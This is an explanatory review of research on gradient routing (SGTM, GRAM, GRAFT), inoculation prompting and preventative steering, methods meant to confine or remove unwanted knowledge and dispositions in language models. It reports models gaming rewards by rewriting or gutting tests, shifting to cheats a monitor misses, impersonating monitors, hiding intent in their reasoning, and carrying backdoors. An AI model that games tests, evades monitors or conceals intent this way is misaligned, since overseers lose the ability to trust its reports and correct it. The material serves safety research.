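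Filtering got much worse as soon as it missed a few stories. When the researchers left 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM produced a model with a Spanish loss close to that of a model trained with a perfect filter. But its English was somewhat worse, about as good as that of the model with the 99% filter 80% of the way through training. In a wider comparison, the researchers varied how much Spanish the classifier caught and how much English it flagged by mistake. SGTM's advantage in removing Spanish was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of it. Filtering could match SGTM only when the classifier caught all of it.

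To put a number on leakage, the researchers trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish. They could then find the amount of Spanish that would give an ordinary model the same Spanish loss as the ablated one:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the routed training}}$$

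In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The ablated model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. For the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

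Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, whatever share of the Spanish was unlabelled. This happened even though the removable part stayed the same size, so that its share of the MLP neurons fell from an eighth to about 3%. The larger models also trained on more text, which may partly explain the trend. It is unclear whether the trend would continue in models thousands of times larger. Even if the percentage that leaks keeps falling, total leakage could rise, because a larger training set is likely to contain more unlabelled examples.

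The leakage figures may also be too low. Deleting part of a network can make some words extremely improbable without removing everything the model has learned about them. In their other experiments on these stories, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by fitting an adjustment to every token's score before measuring the loss. They left out this correction when measuring leakage, to simplify the comparison between model sizes.

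They also looked for absorption in the gradients. They gave new stories to a model trained with complete labels, without applying any masks, and measured the size of each part's gradient relative to the size of that part's parameters. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the removable part than in the retained part, and English stories did the opposite. Spanish stories also produced much larger gradients in the removable part than English stories did.

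In the retained part, however, the gradients for Spanish were almost as large as those for English, which is surprising if that part learns so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. The measurement therefore supports the idea that unlabelled Spanish trains the removable part, but gives much less support to the third step of the hypothesis, that the retained part learns less.

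### What removing biology costs

The researchers created the labelling errors in the story experiments, but the errors in the Wikipedia experiment, which used a 254-million-parameter model, occurred naturally. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned topics to whole articles, and Shilov and colleagues flagged the articles whose main topic was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. An article on medicine could contain a lot of biology and still go unflagged.

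The table compares SGTM with two filters in terms of training compute. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. A figure of 38% means an ordinary model could match the result with 38% less training compute. High figures are therefore good for biology and bad for the other subjects.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
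|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The figures are negative because all the models trained for the same length of time, so the filtered ones spent more of it on general subjects. SGTM slowed general training by about 5% or 6% (the paper contains both numbers). The difference is larger when SGTM is compared with the weak filter, which used the same labels, because the filtered model did better than an ordinary one.

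SGTM left the model with less knowledge of biology than the strict filter did, even though the model had trained on all the medicine and chemistry articles that the strict filter removed. Absorption would explain this if the removable part of the model learned the biology in those articles. The extra loss was spread widely across biological text rather than concentrated in a few words that the model could no longer produce. Results were similar when Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare.

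But the model also lost a lot of knowledge of neighbouring subjects that it should have kept, far more than the model trained with the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM still offers the better trade-off. If training of the filtered models stops when they know as little about these subjects as the SGTM model, they know more biology than it does. That comparison is fair for a developer who cares most about removing biology, but a 38% loss is a serious drawback for one who needs a model that is good at medicine.

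### A removable part for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once and to larger models. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives each unwanted subject its own removable part of the model, so a developer can offer different subjects to different users after a single training run.

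In GRAM, every MLP consists of a large core and several small modules, one for each subject. In most of the experiments a module was about a tenth as wide as an ordinary MLP. The type of text determines which parts take part in the prediction and which parts learn:

- For text labelled as virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, while the other modules are switched off. The module always learns. The core, along with the rest of the network, learns from only some of the batches, chosen at random.
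- For general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. On some batches a randomly chosen module is also switched on and learns too, which trains the core to work with or without the modules.
- For unlabelled text, everything is switched on and everything learns.

In the main experiments, half of the labelled batches on a special subject also updated the core, so GRAM lets some of the unwanted learning through by design. Roland and colleagues measured the effect with the compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. When they raised the share of labelled batches that updated the core from none to all in a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories and from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose modules were switched on. On deleted topics it rose from 0.69 to 0.89. A developer who wants cleaner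 removal therefore has to accept a somewhat weaker model.

Even at the strict end of that range, the model did well on deleted topics, because general stories contain much of what it needs to predict them. Filtering has the same limitation. In the main comparison on children's stories, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.77 for GRAM and 0.78 for filtered models.

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One GRAM model, in its various configurations, performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered data.

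The researchers also tested a simpler method, in which they trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained a LoRA adapter for each special subject. With complete labels, these adapters did about as well as GRAM, presumably because the frozen model had never learned the special subjects. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together. Turning on all four modules left GRAM's performance on virology unchanged, while turning on all four adapters made the model worse at every subject.

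GRAM had a clearer advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters and hid the labels on half of the text. The filtered model and the adapter method treated all unlabelled text as general, so they learned the special subjects from it in the ordinary way. With every module or adapter removed, the results were:

| Method | Special subjects (lower is better) | General text (higher is better) |
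|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.85 | 0.99 |

These compute ratios are averages over three training runs. GRAM gave good results in this test only after the researchers shrank each module from a tenth of an MLP's width to about an eightieth. They attribute the advantage to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

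Roland and colleagues also compared the methods at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, this time with complete labels. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With both methods, larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed subjects, though they were still better at those subjects than smaller models. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model's progress on any subject consists mostly of learning general language, which it can get from other text, and that more of the progress depends on specialist text as models grow.

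Each of the two largest sizes had only one training run, and the 5-billion-parameter run also used a different procedure. Developers often add up gradients from several small batches before updating the parameters. In the smaller GRAM runs, this mixed gradients from general text into the modules' updates. In a test at 200 million parameters, keeping the gradients separate raised the compute ratio on retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on removed subjects. The trend for removal is therefore probably sound, but the jump in GRAM's performance on retained subjects at the largest size is not evidence that scale helps.

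Roland and colleagues report that, as of July 2026, Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not applied GRAM to its production models. They do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. This is a serious gap for dispositions, because developers deliberately shape how a model behaves during that later training.

### When the missing labels have something in common

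All these experiments remove knowledge of a subject or a language, and the direct tests of missing labels mostly withheld labels without regard to the examples' content. These conditions are very favourable for absorption, because every unlabelled Spanish story had close counterparts among the labelled ones, and what the removable part learned from those also applied to it.

A monitor looking for bad behaviour is likely to catch the clumsy cases and miss the well-hidden ones. This matters especially in reinforcement learning, the setting that Ward and colleagues studied. The unflagged examples may then have much less in common with the flagged ones. In the two-parameter network, suppose $f$ has learned to supply only 0.2 of what the unflagged examples require, instead of 0.8. Training on them then brings $r$ to 0.4, four times as high as before. The results for California and virology suggest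 that absorption can extend beyond the flagged examples, but only to words with closely related meanings. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question.

A small leak could also matter more for a disposition than for knowledge. A model that has learned 1% of the available Spanish can't hold a conversation in it, but it may need very few examples to pick up a harmful habit. Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to install a simple backdoor. If 1% leakage also applied to backdoors, which these experiments did not test, 25,000 unflagged documents would affect the retained part about as much as 250 affected an ordinary model.

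Even that estimate assumes that the removable part has already learned the backdoor from other documents that somebody flagged. If nobody recognizes any example of a covert goal, no mask routes it to the removable part, and the retained part learns it along with everything else.

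## Can unwanted behaviour be confined while it is learned by reinforcement?

A model that learns to predict text trains on a fixed collection of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples by attempting the training tasks, so its current behaviour determines what it learns from next, including which kinds of cheating appear in its attempts. A cheat has to appear in an attempt before training can reinforce it, and training then makes it more common if it earns a high reward.

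Reward hacking has already had effects outside training. Ward and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Why penalties can backfire

The obvious way to use a monitor is to penalize the attempts it flags. Suppose a coding model knows two ways to cheat, each earning the full reward of 1, while honest work earns 0.6 on average because the model sometimes fails. The monitor detects only one of the cheats. A penalty of 2 lowers the reward for that cheat to −1, and training soon eliminates it. The other cheat still earns more than honest work, so it becomes more common. Eventually the monitor flags nothing, although the model may be cheating on most tasks. A larger penalty makes no difference, because it applies only to the cheat that has already disappeared. Discarding the flagged attempts has the same weakness, because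 the undetected cheat still earns 1.

Ward and colleagues cite several cases of this kind in which the monitor was a language model. Some models learned to cheat too subtly for the monitor to notice, and others learned to trick the monitor by impersonating it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model could edit the tests for its own code. At first the model rewrote the grading scripts openly. Under stronger optimization it kept cheating at a high rate but wrote reasoning that hid its intent.

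Gradient routing instead uses the monitor to determine which parameters learn from an attempt, and leaves the reward unchanged. A cheat that the monitor misses then gets no more reward than one it catches, so the model has no incentive to switch to undetected cheats.

### A gridworld with two experts

Cloud and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 on a very small problem, in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid. One square holds a diamond, which the researchers want the agent to reach, and another holds a ghost, which they want it to avoid. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one, or after 32 steps.

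At the start of each episode, each of the two special squares, the diamond and the ghost, comes under oversight with a fixed probability, such as 5%. If the agent finishes on a square under oversight, the training procedure receives a label identifying it. Otherwise the label shows only that the agent reached one of the two. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it could learn to behave well on those and badly elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues point out that no reward function could specify the wanted behaviour, because the diamond and the ghost produce the same label without oversight.

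The agent's network contains two experts, $D$ for the diamond and $G$ for the ghost, and a gate that mixes their outputs:

$$h(s) = g(s)\,D(s) + \big(1-g(s)\big)\,G(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the grid and $g(s)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the gate computes from it. A final layer turns $h(s)$ into probabilities for the four possible moves. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching either the diamond or the ghost. If the label shows that it reached the diamond, the episode updates $D$ but not $G$, and an extra term in the loss trains the gate to give $D$ more weight. An episode labelled as reaching the ghost does the reverse. Episodes without a full label update both experts in the ordinary way. After training, the researchers set $g$ to 1 everywhere, which removes the ghost expert from the calculation.

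Two other agents served as comparisons. The penalized agent received a reward of −1 for reaching the ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching a special square in any other circumstances. The filtered agent trained only on episodes whose outcome was fully known. With 5% oversight, the routed agent performed about as well as these two did with 30%. The penalized agent came close to the best strategy for its flawed reward, which was to avoid the ghost under oversight and otherwise walk to it whenever it was nearer than the diamond. The filtered agent failed to learn the task properly at any oversight level below 40%, however long it trained.

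Both the routing and the trained gate were necessary. When the researchers fixed the gate at one half during training, the experts specialized at first, but on average the difference between them faded. With a trained gate but no routing, the experts didn't specialize reliably.

The routed agent's one clear flaw was that it would walk into the ghost if the ghost lay on the shortest path to the diamond, though it almost never sought the ghost out. Cloud and colleagues also trained an agent on a random sample of episodes with full labels, which the rules of the problem would not normally allow. With 10% of the episodes, that agent needed three to four times as many training steps to reach the routed agent's performance, but its final score was about 0.2 higher because it had learned to go round the ghost.

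This flaw arises because a labelled ghost episode never updates the diamond expert, so that expert never learns to treat the ghost as an obstacle. Deleting the other expert removes an attraction to the ghost but doesn't create an aversion to it. A language model that had lost its disposition to cheat could likewise still do something harmful if that were the quickest route to a legitimate goal.

### How GRAFT works

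The gridworld agent had 273,000 parameters and was trained from scratch. Ward and colleagues developed Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT) for language models that have already been pretrained. GRAFT freezes the existing model and adds two adapters of equal size to every layer, one retained and one removable. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer. Together, the adapters have 56.6 million parameters, about 0.7% of the model's size. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so they have no effect until training begins.

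Each training step has five stages:

1. With both adapters switched on, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the reward function scores them.
2. The monitor flags the attempts it recognizes as cheating. Their rewards don't change.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the others in its group to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage it.
4. The model also makes some attempts in a separate anchor environment, with the removable adapter switched off.
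5. The training algorithm updates the adapters, multiplying the gradient from each attempt by the factors in the table.

| Attempt | Adapters in use | Factor for the retained adapter | Factor for the removable adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | Both | 1 | 1 |
| Flagged | Both | 0 | 2 |
| Anchor | Retained only | 1 | No update |

When training ends, the developer deletes the removable adapter.

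The factor of 2 makes up for the update that the retained adapter doesn't receive, as it would in the two-parameter network. Without this factor, the complete model would learn flagged cheats more slowly than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a weak penalty, which the method is supposed to avoid.

The comparison in the third stage also needs adjusting. Ward and colleagues start from a standard algorithm called GRPO, which computes an advantage for every attempt. An attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group. GRAFT leaves the flagged attempts out of that average:

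$$\hat{a}_\tau = \frac{r_\tau - \bar{r}_{\text{unflagged}}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

- $r_\tau$ is the reward of attempt $\tau$.
- $\bar{r}_{\text{unflagged}}$ is the average reward of the unflagged attempts in the group. If every attempt has a flag, GRAFT uses the average of them all.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the rewards in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

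Suppose a group contains two flagged cheats, one honest success and one honest failure, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.75, so before the division by $\sigma$, ordinary GRPO gives the honest success an advantage of +0.25 and the failure −0.75. Only these two attempts update the retained adapter, so on balance training would push it away from its current behaviour. Subtracting the average of the unflagged attempts alone, 0.5, gives the success +0.5 and the failure −0.5, which sum to zero. The cheats get +0.5 each, but the retained adapter doesn't learn from them.

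GRAFT also adjusts the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam, a common optimizer, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its gradients usually are. Suppose that without routing each adapter would have a gradient of 1 at every step, half of it from flagged attempts. Routing multiplies the flagged half by 0 for the retained adapter and by 2 for the removable one, so their gradients become 0.5 and 1.5. Adam would divide the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so both adapters would again take steps of size 1. The mask would still determine which attempts each adapter learned from, but it would no longer affect how far each one moved. GRAFT therefore estimates the usual size from the gradients as they would have been without routing. Here that size is 1 for both adapters, so the steps remain 0.5 and 1.5.

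The researchers also tried LoRA adapters, which confined behaviour less well. Their explanation is that two LoRA adapters on the same weight matrix add up to a single change in that matrix, much like $a$ and $b$ in the toy network whose output was $(a+b)x$. If each adapter were a full matrix, an unflagged attempt would give both exactly the same gradient, so they would tend to learn the same things. Adapters made of extra neurons have separate incoming weights and separate activity, so they have more room to learn different things.

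An undetected cheat can still update the retained adapter, so GRAFT can succeed only if such cheats are rare during training or have little effect on that adapter.

### Cheating at Countdown

Ward and colleagues ran their main experiment in an environment that Khalifa and colleagues had built around the number game Countdown. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses every number once and equals the target. With 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, it could simply add all three. The problem comes as two short Python files, one for the solution and one containing a test. The model has to return both files, and it earns the reward if its solution passes the test that it returns. It can cheat in three ways:

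- It can replace the test with one that always passes.
- It can remove the part of the test that checks whether the expression uses each number once.
- It can change the numbers or the target to make the problem easier.

The monitor in this experiment flags every case of the first cheat and no cases of the other two.

The starting model already cheated occasionally. Ward and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 15,599 solutions that Khalifa and colleagues collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, so that it would discover cheating consistently during reinforcement learning. All of these solutions passed the test, but about 1.2% did so by cheating. Of eight open models that Khalifa and colleagues trained by reinforcement alone, only two learned to cheat, but Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning after being fine-tuned on the o4-mini solutions. Before any reinforcement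 learning, Ward and colleagues' fine-tuned model cheated on 4.7% of problems: 2.0% by replacing the test, 1.6% by removing the check, 0.8% by changing the problem and 0.4% in other ways.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for flagged attempts eliminated the first cheat, but the model learned to remove the check instead, on about 26% of problems. Changing the size of the penalty gave similar results. A developer who could see only the rewards and the monitor's flags would have thought training had gone well. Ward and colleagues simulated such a developer by scoring each trained model on its reward minus twice its rate of flagged cheating. Excluding GRAFT, this selection method favoured a penalized model that actually cheated on 28% of problems.

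Before deletion, the model trained with GRAFT replaced the test on up to 38% of problems. After deletion, it cheated on 1.6% of problems, averaged over eight training runs. The two cheats that the monitor couldn't detect never became more common than at the start. In a control experiment, the researchers trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one. That model still cheated on about 22% of problems, so adding and deleting an adapter is not enough without the routing.

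GRAFT also taught the model to play the game. On a version of the problems without the two files, where cheating is impossible, the proportion solved rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. That is a gain of 19 percentage points, although the paper's main text gives it as roughly 16. Only the best of the alternatives did as well. Training with no intervention did much worse, because two of the three runs collapsed and ended far below the starting model. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering, which encourage cheating during training and withdraw the encouragement afterwards, reduced cheating less than GRAFT and taught the task less well.

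It is surprising that the final rate of cheating is below the starting rate of 4.7%, because deleting an adapter can't remove cheating that was already in the frozen parameters. Presumably the retained adapter learned enough from honest successes that honest solutions replaced many of the original cheats.

Penalties can work in this environment. Every way of cheating involves editing one of the files, so comparing the returned files with the originals catches all of them. Khalifa and colleagues used this check to penalize cheating in Qwen2.5-7B, a similar model, and brought its cheating below 20% while its honest performance kept improving. Removing the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning worked even better. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than with any other method they tried. The 26% figure for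 penalties therefore reflects the blind spot that Ward and colleagues deliberately built into their monitor. Ward and colleagues don't measure how often real monitors have blind spots that a model can learn to exploit.

### Six small environments

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in six simpler tasks, using SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters. In each task, some extra behaviour earns reward that it shouldn't, and the monitor misses one form of it. Cheating is possible on only half of the problems, which the model can learn to tell apart from the rest.

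| Task | Cheat | Form that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase once | Repeating it several times | Repeats with other words in between |
| Add three-digit numbers | Using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | Answers without "indeed" |
| Sort a list of numbers | Copying the list unsorted | Copies with commas or other additions |
| Answer questions about objects | Using the same four words | Answers where "indeed" is the only one |
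| Name the country a city is in | Using the same four words | Answers without "indeed" |
| Answer questions from a boss or a student | Using flattering words such as "lovely" | Flattery without "beautiful" |

One question about objects was "What color is a banana?" The answer "A banana is yellow" earned 1.0. Both "A banana is actually yellow" and "A banana is indeed yellow" earned 1.1, but the monitor flagged only the first. Without intervention, the model learned to use both words often. The penalty for a flagged answer in this task was 10, so an answer with "actually" earned −8.9, while one with "indeed" still earned 1.1. The penalized model consistently used "indeed" in its answers.

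Across the six tasks, models trained with penalties or filtering cheated almost entirely in ways the monitor could not detect. The complete GRAFT model also cheated, but showed no tendency to avoid detectable forms. After deletion, it cheated less than the models trained with any other method and did better at the intended tasks than the starting model, though the penalized models often did better still.

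The anchor training in these experiments included a penalty, so they do not test routing alone. The researchers found it hard to devise a separate anchor environment for such a small model, so they used the same task with the removable adapter switched off and deducted 2 points from flagged attempts. One attempt in five was made with that adapter off, which gave the retained adapter some opportunity to learn unwanted behaviour that the monitor missed.

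In another version, the anchor attempts came only from problems where cheating was impossible. The released model then never cheated, even with 16 routed attempts for every anchor attempt. Penalties failed to eliminate cheating in five of the six tasks, even when half of the attempts were on problems where cheating was impossible. But Ward and colleagues concede that the anchor attempts alone might explain why the model got better at the intended tasks.

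### Weaker monitors and false alarms

A real monitor will also miss some of the cheats it is designed to catch. The researchers simulated this by flagging each detectable cheat with a probability of 50%, 25% or 10%. GRAFT produced less cheating than penalties at all three rates, and in many tasks it reduced cheating considerably even at 10%. But it often left the model worse at the intended task than penalties did.

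Which cases the monitor misses can matter more than how many. Ward and colleagues reversed the monitor in three tasks, so that it caught only what it had previously missed. GRAFT still mostly worked in the tasks about cities and about questions from a boss or student, but in the addition task the released model cheated about 60% of the time.

They attribute the two successes to the large share of cheating that remained detectable. The initial detection rates only partly fit this explanation. Before training, the reversed monitor would have caught about a fifth of the cheating in the addition task and two fifths in the task about cities. But the monitor for questions about objects also caught only about a fifth of the initial cheating, and GRAFT worked there. Something else must matter too, perhaps how the different cheats develop during training.

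All of these monitors miss some unwanted behaviour, but they never flag honest work, as a real monitor sometimes would. A false alarm would send what the model learns from honest work to the removable adapter, which the developer would then delete. The 2026 blog post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* points out that the earlier papers on gradient routing also varied only the number of missed examples.

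The post describes an attempt to do without a monitor's labels, using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and coding problems with a loophole in the grading. The author computed the average difference between the model's internal activity on cheating and honest solutions, and used this direction to sort new solutions. This appeared to eliminate cheating, but so did a direction computed from the difference between vampires and werewolves. To save time, the author had added ready-made cheating solutions to the training data but no honest ones from the same source, so many unrelated features could separate the two groups. When the model wrote all the solutions itself, no direction computed this way sorted them accurately enough.

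The author then used such directions only to set the starting values of two adapters, hoping that cheating would settle in one of them. Deleting that adapter reduced cheating from 52.9% to 19.5%. But with the starting values reversed, the released model cheated 22% of the time, and a test of 32 problems can't reliably distinguish 22% from 19.5%. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that starting values can replace a monitor.

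### Three possible explanations

Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why the retained adapter might learn so little from undetected cheating.

The first explanation is that detected cheating keeps the model from exploring other cheats. In Countdown, the complete model soon learns to replace the test, which earns the full reward on every problem. It then has little to gain from discovering another cheat, so it rarely produces one, and the retained adapter has few examples to learn from. This fits the Countdown result, where undetectable cheating never took hold. It doesn't fit some of the small environments, where the complete model kept producing undetectable cheats throughout training. It also can't explain the results of a fine-tuning test on a 32-billion-parameter model, where the training examples were fixed in advance.

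The researchers call the next possibility inoculation. The model makes its attempts with both adapters on, so what the removable adapter has learned from detected cheats may also make undetected cheats more likely. Training changes a model less when it reinforces something the model was already likely to do. In a simplified case with two possible actions, the effect of each reinforced attempt is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen action. If the removable adapter raises the probability of an undetected cheat from 10% to 90%, reinforcing each such cheat has a ninth of the effect it would otherwise have had.

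In reinforcement learning, though, raising the probability of a cheat also raises the number of cheating examples the model trains on. At 90% there are nine times as many as at 10%, which exactly cancels the reduction in each example's effect. The total effect is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so in this case it falls below its original level only when the probability rises above 90%. Inoculation should therefore be more dependable in fine-tuning, where the number of cheating examples is fixed.

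The remaining explanation is absorption, which Ward and colleagues define as the removable adapter taking a larger share of each update because it already contains useful features, as the removable neuron with the larger weights did in the earlier example. Cloud and colleagues used the word more broadly, to also include the way the removable part reduces the error on related examples, which Ward and colleagues treat as inoculation.

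Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for absorption in this sense is weak. In exploratory experiments on small environments, they didn't find the strong difference between the adapters' gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported for Spanish and English. They do have some evidence that inoculation doesn't fully explain GRAFT's effect. In the fine-tuning test, GRAFT did better than a method that trains the removable adapter on cheating first and then freezes it, so that it can still inoculate the retained adapter but can't absorb anything more.

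How far the method can be trusted depends on which explanation is right. If preempted exploration explains most of the Countdown result, that result depended on the monitor recognizing a cheat that was easy to learn and earned as much reward as any other. An undetected cheat that earned a higher reward would probably have spread through the complete model's attempts, and every instance would have updated the retained adapter.

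### Where GRAFT fails

The complete model can cheat during training, and sometimes it does nothing else. In the original sorting task, the problems on which cheating got no reward came with an instruction to reply with only the sorted list. Ward and colleagues replaced that instruction with a subtler clue, which was that the largest number came first. The model didn't learn to use the clue and copied the list unsorted on every problem, including those where copying got no reward, so it almost never produced a sorted list for training to reinforce. Deleting the removable adapter then left a model that hadn't learned to sort. Penalties did slightly better in this case because they reduced the reward for copying, which encouraged the model to try sorting.

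Honest skills can also end up in the removable adapter and be lost when it is removed, as ordinary skills could in SGTM. Ward and colleagues suggest this is another reason GRAFT often does worse than penalties at the intended task. They describe the choice between the two as a trade-off, since penalties make learning more effective but risk teaching the model to exploit the monitor. A developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

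Anchor training is meant to address a further problem, which Cloud and colleagues had foreseen. After part of the network is deleted, the rest may have to handle situations that only the deleted part was trained to handle. Without anchor training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six small environments and below the starting model's level in another.

In Countdown, leaving out anchor training made no significant difference. Without it, the released model solved 77.8% of the problems and cheated on 0.4%, compared with 79.2% and 1.6% with it. Ward and colleagues suspect that longer training would have made it necessary.

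A good anchor environment may be hard to find. It should be similar enough to the real task to keep the retained adapter working, but offer no opportunity to cheat. If the model can cheat there undetected, training reinforces the cheating directly in the part of the model that the developer will release. For Countdown, the researchers used ordinary programming problems from the website LeetCode. Training on those problems alone didn't teach the model to cheat, but improved its Countdown performance only slightly. For harder tasks, they suggest using easier versions that people can check thoroughly.

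## What other methods let a model learn a trait and then remove it?

GRAFT's removable adapter may protect the rest of the model partly by making cheating more likely during training, an effect that Ward and colleagues call inoculation. Several other methods rely on this effect alone. They induce the unwanted trait with something the developer can remove later, such as a sentence in the prompt, a vector added to the model's internal activations, or an adapter trained in advance. Because the trait is already present, training is less likely to build it into the parameters that the developer keeps. These methods don't mask gradients, so developers don't have to flag individual training examples.

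In the two-parameter network, suppose the developer sets $f$ to a strength $s$, freezes it, and trains $r$ alone. Training stops when the two add up to 1, so

$$r = 1 - s$$

If $s$ is 1, $r$ never moves, and removing $f$ returns the prediction to 0. If $s$ is 0.6, $r$ learns the missing 0.4, which remains after $f$ is removed. If $s$ is 1.5, $r$ goes to −0.5, and the finished model leans away from the trait. The source also has to be specific to the trait. If it also supplied the skill the developer wanted, training would teach the model little of that skill.

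### Asking for the bad behaviour

The simplest method is to ask for the trait during training and leave the request out afterward. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open model, on programming problems with dishonest solutions. Each solution returned a fixed value that passed the one visible test but would fail on other inputs. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model cheated in the same way. The researchers trained another version with a sentence added to every problem asking for code that worked only on the visible test, and they left the sentence out when they used the model. This version cheated less and solved more problems correctly than the first. With two of the four wordings they tried, it even programmed better than the model had before fine-tuning, although every solution it trained on was a cheat. The researchers think it still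 learned to follow instructions and write valid Python.

The method also worked in three other settings. In one, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience all had high scores in the training data, and the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy a model lost by learning this false pattern. In another, the user in the training data was always right, which taught the model to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this habit. The last setting used persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit, and four of the five instructions made the model's replies less abusive.

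Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In the experiment on agreeing with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". As a rough guide, Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the instruction that most often produces the bad behaviour before training. In four of their five cases, how often an instruction did this correlated with the protection it gave, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. We would expect this from the formula above, since a stronger source leaves less for $r$ to learn.

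Tan and colleagues independently developed the same idea, also in October 2025. According to Wichers and colleagues, Tan's group found that it reduces emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes harmful much more generally. The method has since been used in reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used it to cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production training environments.

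A developer has to know about the behaviour beforehand to write an instruction that asks for it. The instruction may also become less effective with longer training. Wichers and colleagues found signs of this in preliminary experiments on programming and Reddit replies.

### When the instruction becomes a trigger

Another possible explanation for these results is that the model learns to show the trait only when the instruction is present, instead of learning less of it. The model would still behave well on ordinary prompts, but the trait would remain in its parameters, and a suitable prompt could elicit it.

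None of the instructions made Qwen2-7B cheat before training, presumably because it was a base model that had never learned to follow instructions. They still protected the model, which suggests that it may have learned during training to connect the instruction with the cheating. Even if so, the instruction's meaning seems to matter, because unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, gave much less protection.

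*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested whether the trait would come back. In eight training runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned from examples of insecure code, always with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting models still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions under some harmless system prompts. Riché and colleagues got similar results with smaller models. For example, the bad behaviour came back when the system prompt said the model was *not* a malicious, evil assistant, or called it surprising and mysterious in a sentence of the same form.

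Riché and colleagues call these prompts surprising backdoors. Nobody intended them, but as with planted backdoors, a tester may see only good behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger and tries to remove its effect by training the model to answer with the prompt as it would have without it. This requires knowing the trigger, which the developer does here because they wrote it.

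### Steering towards the trait

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in July 2025 in their work on persona vectors, replaces the instruction with a change to the model's internal activity. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. During training, the developer adds the vector $v$ to the activity $h$ at some layer:

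$$h \leftarrow h + c\,v$$

The number $c$ sets the strength of the added vector. Because the vector already makes the model show the trait during training, the training examples do less to teach it. After training, the developer stops adding the vector.

For the Countdown experiments, Ward and colleagues computed $v$ as the average difference in activity between attempts that cheated and attempts that did not. Before training, they tried $v$ at different layers and chose the layer where it caused the most cheating. This follows the same logic as choosing the instruction that best produces the behaviour, and it also requires examples of the behaviour in advance.

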